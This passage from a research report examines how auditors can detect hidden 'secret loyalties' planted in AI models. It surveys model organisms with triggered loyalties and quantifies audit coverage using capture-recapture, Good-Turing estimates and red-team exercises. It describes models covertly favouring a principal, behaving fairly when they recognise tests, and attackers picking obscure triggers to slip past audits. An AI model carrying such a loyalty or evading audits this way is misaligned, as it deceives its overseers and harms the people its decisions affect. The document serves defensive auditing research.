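Kwon argued that a general loyalty, a goal covering many kinds of task, is harder to teach a model than a link between a trigger and a response. A reader strongly disagreed, arguing that a current model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how someone secretly working for it would act. Its training data also describes countless advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who hid their agendas. On this view, training only has to connect what the model has already learned to its own behaviour.

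Kwon agreed that the model wouldn't need to learn these facts and that the original wording was imprecise. But a model can know what a principal wants without being disposed to pursue it. Kwon doubted that a loyalty learned from conversations about helping the Party would carry over to, say, coding work on an American military drone programme. Kwon also thought that subtle favouritism or playing a known character is very different from reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf. The reader thought the two would be about equally easy to teach, and suggested the best way to find out was to try.

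The Terminator result partly supports the reader, since the model drew on knowledge that its new training hadn't supplied. Lamerton and Roger's results partly support Kwon, because the loyalty they trained needed far more examples than a simple backdoor and still did badly with Petri. But they used small, older models, and a more capable model might generalise better. The reader also accepted that a loyal model's actions would be less predictable if its training contained little about the principal. An attacker with an obscure principal might therefore escape the auditors' list but get a model that lacks the knowledge to help.

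### The missing test models

No published test model appears to have a broad, judgement-based loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls it an open question whether anyone can build one with current methods, and Lamerton and Kwon still plan to explore that question in their research stream at MATS.

The existing models fall short in different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues made an AuditBench model loyal to Russia's interests. Its loyalty covers a whole subject, policy discussions, but its design doesn't require it to judge when helping Russia is worth the risk. *Telling FIBS* describes a model that steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, if its instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer. It behaves normally for free users, so it acts on its loyalty only under a fixed, narrow condition.

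The July 2026 hackathon produced more narrow examples. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 released ten small models loyal to undisclosed principals in five categories, all with specific triggers. In *sl-organism-a-7b*, Alamerton offered entrants a challenge model and asked them to find out whether it had a loyalty with a narrow, private trigger.

The closest match by name is ShayanShamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, which includes models labelled both "broad" and "contextual". Some favour Coca-Cola or Pepsi over its rival, and one promotes *Shrek* as the best film ever made. They act without a password whenever a relevant topic comes up, and they vary what they say to suit the conversation. But the *Shrek* model behaves normally on any subject except films, and nobody has shown that what the soft-drink models say depends on whether it would help the company. The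 *LoyalLens* models are no closer a match, since their favouritism barely changed with the stakes.

Later training might broaden a narrow loyalty. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* starts from models like Lamerton and Roger's and reports that constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles, had this effect. If that also happens in commercial models, a developer's ordinary training could change an attacker's carefully chosen condition and create near misses for auditors to find. But a model that acts on its loyalty in more situations isn't necessarily judging which of them matter.

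The lack of a published example is only weak evidence that broad loyalties are hard to build, because researchers have reasons not to publish one. The LoyalLens developers withheld their training method, and one of the people who wrote the research agenda favours publishing studies of loyal models without describing how to make them. The lack of an example also means that nobody has measured how often a broad, judgement-based loyalty would become apparent before the decision it was meant to influence.

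## What a clean audit shows when the list may be incomplete

Even without such measurements, officials will have to decide how far to trust a model that has passed an audit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), testers who find no risks can't conclude that the risks are low, because testing often misses bugs, especially when access or resources are limited. A short calculation shows that how much trust a clean result justifies in a stratified audit depends mostly on whether the auditors listed the right situation at all.

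### The limit set by coverage

Suppose the procurement model does have a hidden loyalty, and the auditors have sorted possible situations into groups. *Coverage*, or *c*, is the probability that the true combination of principal and activation condition lies within one of those groups. The auditors run *n* tests in each group, and in the right group the loyalty shows in any one test with probability *r*. All *n* tests miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If the right group isn't on the list, the auditors have no chance of finding the loyalty, so overall

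P(detection) = *c* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ)

The part in brackets gets closer to 1 as *n* grows but never passes it, so no amount of testing can raise the chance of detection above *c*.

The table uses two values of *r* from Lamerton and Roger, 70% for their main models in prepared conversations and 5% for the diluted models with a fully informed Petri.

| Tests per group | *r* = 5%, *c* = 0.6 | *r* = 5%, *c* = 0.95 | *r* = 70%, *c* = 0.6 | *r* = 70%, *c* = 0.95 |
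|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 14% | 58% | 92% |
| 20 | 38% | 61% | 60% | 95% |
| 60 | 57% | 91% | 60% | 95% |
| 200 | 60% | 95% | 60% | 95% |

Extra tests are valuable when the loyalty is unreliable and the auditors have run only a few tests. After about 60 tests per group, the auditors would gain far more from a longer list than from more tests.

Auditors can also make each test more efficient. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs by repeatedly shifting sampling towards half-finished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. This could reduce the number of runs needed in a group where the loyalty seldom shows, but it would not help with a group that nobody listed.

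The formula treats the tests as independent, which makes an audit that repeats one scenario look more likely to detect a loyalty than it is. Suppose the model recognises half of all scenario designs as tests and behaves fairly in those, but acts on its loyalty 70% of the time in the rest. An auditor who runs one design 20 times has a 50% chance of missing the loyalty. If she splits the 20 runs evenly across five designs, that chance falls to about 3%.

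Financial auditors face the same limit. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard for audits of US public companies, separates the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from risks that would remain even if the auditor examined every item. A larger sample reduces only the first. For example, an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts a company has recorded won't discover debts that the company never recorded. Likewise, testing a hundred more radar tenders won't reveal a loyalty that acts only in merger reviews.

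### What to believe after a clean result

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty before any audit. Of 1,000 such models, 50 would have one. If coverage is 0.6 and the auditors catch nearly every loyalty within their list, they catch 30 of the 50 and pass the other 20, along with the 950 fair models. A model that passes then has a 20 in 970 chance of having a loyalty, or about 2.1%. If coverage is 0.95 and the auditors catch 97% of the loyalties within their list, about four of the 50 pass, and the chance falls to about 0.4%.

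In general, if *p* is the probability before the audit and *d* is the chance of detection, a clean result changes the probability to

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

In the first example, all 20 loyalties that the audit missed are outside the list. A second team running the same tests would miss all 20 again, so the probability would stay at 2.1% however many times the model passed. In the second example, between two and three of the four missed loyalties are outside the list, so even there further testing should mostly cover new groups.

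An auditor's estimate of coverage has to include loyalties that no list of situations could reach. If she thinks 30% of hidden loyalties would depend on a password, and her list covers 90% of the others, her coverage is 63%.

The 5% starting figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. An official who started at 30% would still be at about 15% after the weaker audit. One who started at 1% would end at 0.4%, the same figure that the stronger audit produced from 5%. An audit report should therefore state the starting probability and the coverage separately, because readers who saw only the final probability couldn't tell whether it came from good testing or from initial optimism.

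Inspecting the training data and the model's internals can make up for some missing coverage. The appendix to *AS 2315* gives a formula, used by some auditors for planning, that multiplies the chance that a serious error exists by the chance that each safeguard misses it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a loyalty, and officials will accept a 1% chance that it has one and passes every check. If data inspection misses half of all loyalties, the behavioural audit can miss up to 40%, which is just achievable with coverage of 0.6. Without data inspection, the behavioural audit could miss only 20%, which no number of tests could achieve at that coverage. The formula assumes that the two checks fail independently. They might not, since a loyalty subtle enough to get past a reviewer of training data could also be hard to notice in a memo.

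### When a fair model looks loyal

The calculation so far assumes a judge that recognises every loyal act and never mistakes a fair answer for one. Lamerton and Roger compared their AI judge's verdicts with their own on 50 conversations and agreed with 45. In the other five, the judge had reported loyalty where they found none.

Suppose a loyal model gives loyal-looking answers in 70% of tests in the right group. If fair models never gave such answers, one would be enough to identify the loyal model. But if fair models sometimes give them, the auditor has to compare the rate for Company A with the rate for a matched control.

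| How often a fair model looks loyal | Tests for a 97% chance of detection, at the usual 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| Never | 3 |
| 10% | about 16 with A and 16 with the control |
| 40% | about 78 with A and 78 with the control |
| 60% | about 670 with A and 670 with the control |

If a model with a hidden loyalty and an untampered model both look loyal 70% of the time, as the smallest untampered model did with Petri, no number of tests will tell them apart.

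When auditors test many groups, some will also raise false alarms, and a reviewer has to look into each one. A "clean" result then means the reviewers dismissed every alarm, perhaps including a real one. If they wrongly dismiss one real alarm in ten, the 0.4% in the earlier example becomes about 0.9%.

### Estimating coverage

Auditors can't measure coverage by comparing their list with a complete one, because no complete list exists. Ecologists have a similar problem when they can't catch every animal they want to count. They use the *capture-recapture* method, in which they mark the animals from one round of trapping, release them, and see how many of the marked animals turn up in the next round.

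Suppose two teams of auditors work independently. One lists 80 situations, the other lists 60, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's situations, which suggests that it finds about half of all situations. If so, there are about 120 in total (80 × 60 ÷ 40). The combined list has 100 situations, or 83% of the estimated total.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). It tends to underestimate the number. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues) tested it on requirements documents with known numbers of defects, which NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates were usually below the true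 number, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports underestimates, because software inspection doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. If an auditor's estimate of the total is too low, the list will look more complete than it is.

The simple formula assumes that every situation is equally easy to think of. *STAR* (2024) notes that people who search AI models for weaknesses tend to look for familiar ones, so two teams will often list the same things. Suppose there are really 50 obvious situations and 175 obscure ones. The first team lists 45 obvious and 35 obscure situations, and the second lists 40 and 20. If their choices are otherwise independent, they should have 36 obvious and 4 obscure situations in common. The lists then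 have 80 and 60 situations with 40 in common, as before, but the combined list contains only 44% of the true total of 225. If each situation were equally likely to be the target, a clean result would leave a 2.8% chance of a loyalty, but the auditors would have calculated 0.9%.

Auditors can't tell from the overlap alone which case they are in. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, with another 23 runs set aside because of problems with their records. In simulations, Theodoro made two of the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the third log could not record. The interval was hardly any wider, but it contained the true count only 19% of the time. A situation that is hard for every team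 to imagine poses the same problem. More teams with different backgrounds should help, though they could still all miss the same situation.

The *Good-Turing estimate* answers a related question, which is how likely the next case is to be of a kind that nobody has seen. The estimate is the share of cases so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. If an auditor sorts 1,000 of the model's memos by type of decision and 30 types appear once each, about 3% of future memos should be of a type she hasn't seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for this estimate. If *M* is the true probability of an unseen kind, *G* is the estimate and *N* is the number of independent cases, then with probability at least 1 − γ

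|*M* − *G*| ≤ 1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ *N*)

With 1,000 memos and 95% confidence, the allowed error is 16 percentage points, so the guarantee is only that the true figure is below about 19%. With 100,000 memos, the allowed error falls to 1.6 points. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to include kinds of case that appeared too rarely to rely on, as well as those that never appeared. This suits an auditor who needs many examples of a situation to judge how the model handles it.

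*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these ideas to fuzzers, programs that feed generated inputs to software to find flaws. If a fuzzer has found no flaw, the estimate still gives an upper limit on the chance that its next input will reveal one. In tests on six programs, totalling 8.2 months, the estimates were fairly accurate even though the fuzzer chose inputs based on its earlier results. But the limit applies only to inputs from the same fuzzer, so an auditor who generates only defence tenders may soon stop seeing anything new and still learn nothing about how the AI handles merger reviews.

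The Good-Turing estimate also weights situations by how often they occur. If three memos in 300,000 concern tenders in which A meets B, missing them all adds only 0.001% to the unseen share. That is the right weight for ordinary use, but an attacker chooses a situation because it matters to the principal, and perhaps because auditors are unlikely to think of it. Capture-recapture has the same weakness. Even if the auditors have listed 83% of situations, an attacker who has seen the list can always choose from the other 17%, in which case the list covers none of the situations the attacker targets.

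Financial auditors can partly check for omitted items. PCAOB suggests that they look for unrecorded debts by sampling the payments a company made afterwards, because sampling the ledger can't reveal debts that are missing from it. An auditor of the procurement model could similarly draw 60 important decisions at random from the ministry's archive and check how many belong to a group on her list. If all 60 do, she can be about 95% confident that the list covers at least 95% of the important decisions in the archive. *AS 2315* likewise lets an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items conclude that an error rate above 5% is unlikely. But the archive contains only past decisions, and nobody chose them to evade her list, as someone might when choosing a hidden loyalty's targets.

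### Letting an opponent choose the situation

A blind exercise measures how well the auditors' list covers cases chosen to avoid it. The auditors fix their method and show it to a red team, which plays the attacker and writes down a principal and an activation condition. The auditors then prepare their list without seeing that choice, and a referee checks whether any group on the list contains it.

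Davidson proposes experiments for Forethought in which the auditors keep their techniques fixed while the red team looks for an attack that gets past them, and then improve their techniques against that attack. These experiments need a trained model each time, because they also test whether auditors can recognise the loyalty. An exercise that measures only coverage can be done on paper, so researchers could run many more such exercises. But in a paper exercise, the red team might choose a condition that no real model would respond to reliably.

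Each exercise provides only one data point, even if it takes little effort. If the auditors' list contains the red team's choice in 12 of 20 exercises, the best estimate of coverage is 0.6, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.78. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 0.95, the auditors would need 59 successes in a row.

The result will depend on how much the red team knows, so researchers could run the exercise once with a team that knows nothing about the audit and once with a team that has studied the method. Suppose coverage is 0.85 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If the probability of a loyalty starts at 5% and the audit almost always detects one that targets a situation on the list, a clean result lowers that probability to 0.8% in the first case and 3.1% in the second. An auditor who doesn't know how well informed a real attacker would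 be should report both figures.

A red team's targets may still be easier to anticipate than a real attacker's. Briand and colleagues describe an older way of estimating how many defects software contains. Someone plants artificial defects before testing, then counts how many planted and real defects the tester finds. Critics argued that planted defects were much easier to find than real ones. A red team of AI researchers may likewise think of the same politicians and companies as the auditors, and it won't know which obscure official a foreign government has recruited.

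### Situations outside every group

Auditors can put every situation they didn't list into a catch-all group. They can't write scenarios for ones they haven't imagined, so they have to test this group with cases from the model's real work.

The simplest method is to choose cases at random. If the relevant situation makes up one case in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million cases for a 95% chance of including it. The procurement model may not produce that many memos in a decade. If it writes 300,000 a year and three of them concern the tenders the loyalty targets, the auditor has to read about 190,000 of that year's memos for the same chance of including at least one of the three.

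A judge who finds an unfair memo must also recognise that it is unfair. If she wrongly flags one fair memo in a thousand, she would raise about 3,000 false alarms in 3 million cases, while only about three memos would come from the relevant situation.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each prompt in a small set was to produce a harmful answer, then used the highest probabilities to predict the worst result in a much larger set. Using 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse forecasts. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. It also uses the ten riskiest prompts in the small set to estimate how the risk grows with more prompts. If a loyalty has a sharply defined activation condition, even those ten may look normal, and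 the forecast would give no warning.

Random sampling is much better at detecting a loyalty that often affects the model's output. If an auditor reliably checks 3,000 random memos and finds no favouritism, she can be 95% confident that the model shows it in fewer than one memo in a thousand. That would rule out many loyalties that depend on a large number of small favours.

When decisions are rare and high-stakes, auditors can review all of them instead of sampling. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, allows an auditor to examine every item over a certain amount, or every item in a group that consists of a few large ones. *AS 2315* requires a full examination when the auditor judges that any sampling risk is unjustified. A ministry could similarly review the model's advice on every contract worth more than €50 million.

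For this review, an auditor works from the actual file, so she doesn't have to guess any cues. If the cover letter misspells "procurement", the pages are scans or the file contains a password, the cue is already there. She reruns the file several times, each time replacing a different bidder with an invented company that makes the same offer. With 200 such contracts a year, five bidders for each and 80 runs of every version, including the original, this takes 96,000 runs annually. If she finishes before the contract is awarded, the ministry can still disregard biased advice.

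If the auditors' list has coverage of 0.6 and this review would catch half of the loyalties outside it, total coverage rises to 0.8. With a 5% starting probability and near-certain detection of everything covered, clean results from both would leave about a 1% chance of a loyalty, compared with 2.1% for the list alone. But the review produces evidence only as the contracts arise, so the ministry would have little of it on the day it starts using the model.

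The review also covers only what lies above the threshold. The PCAOB does not let auditors project results from items selected for their size onto the rest of the accounts. Similarly, clean reviews of 200 large contracts provide little evidence about the small ones, and some small decisions matter a great deal. For example, a consultancy might be paid €80,000 to write the technical requirements for a new radar, yet its work could determine which company wins a contract worth hundreds of millions.

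Auditors could also review some of the smaller contracts, choosing each with a probability proportional to its value. *AS 2315* lists this among the accepted ways to draw a random sample. If a €50 million contract were certain to be reviewed, a €5 million contract would have a one in ten chance. The €80,000 consultancy contract would have a one in 625 chance, because the probability depends on its price, which doesn't reflect its importance.

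A ministry can partly make up for this by keeping the files and the exact version of the model that advised on them. When the radar contract comes up two years later, auditors can trace the decisions that led to it and rerun the consultancy file through that model with other firms' names. By then the consultancy may have written requirements that only Company A can meet, but the ministry could still rewrite them before it invites bids.
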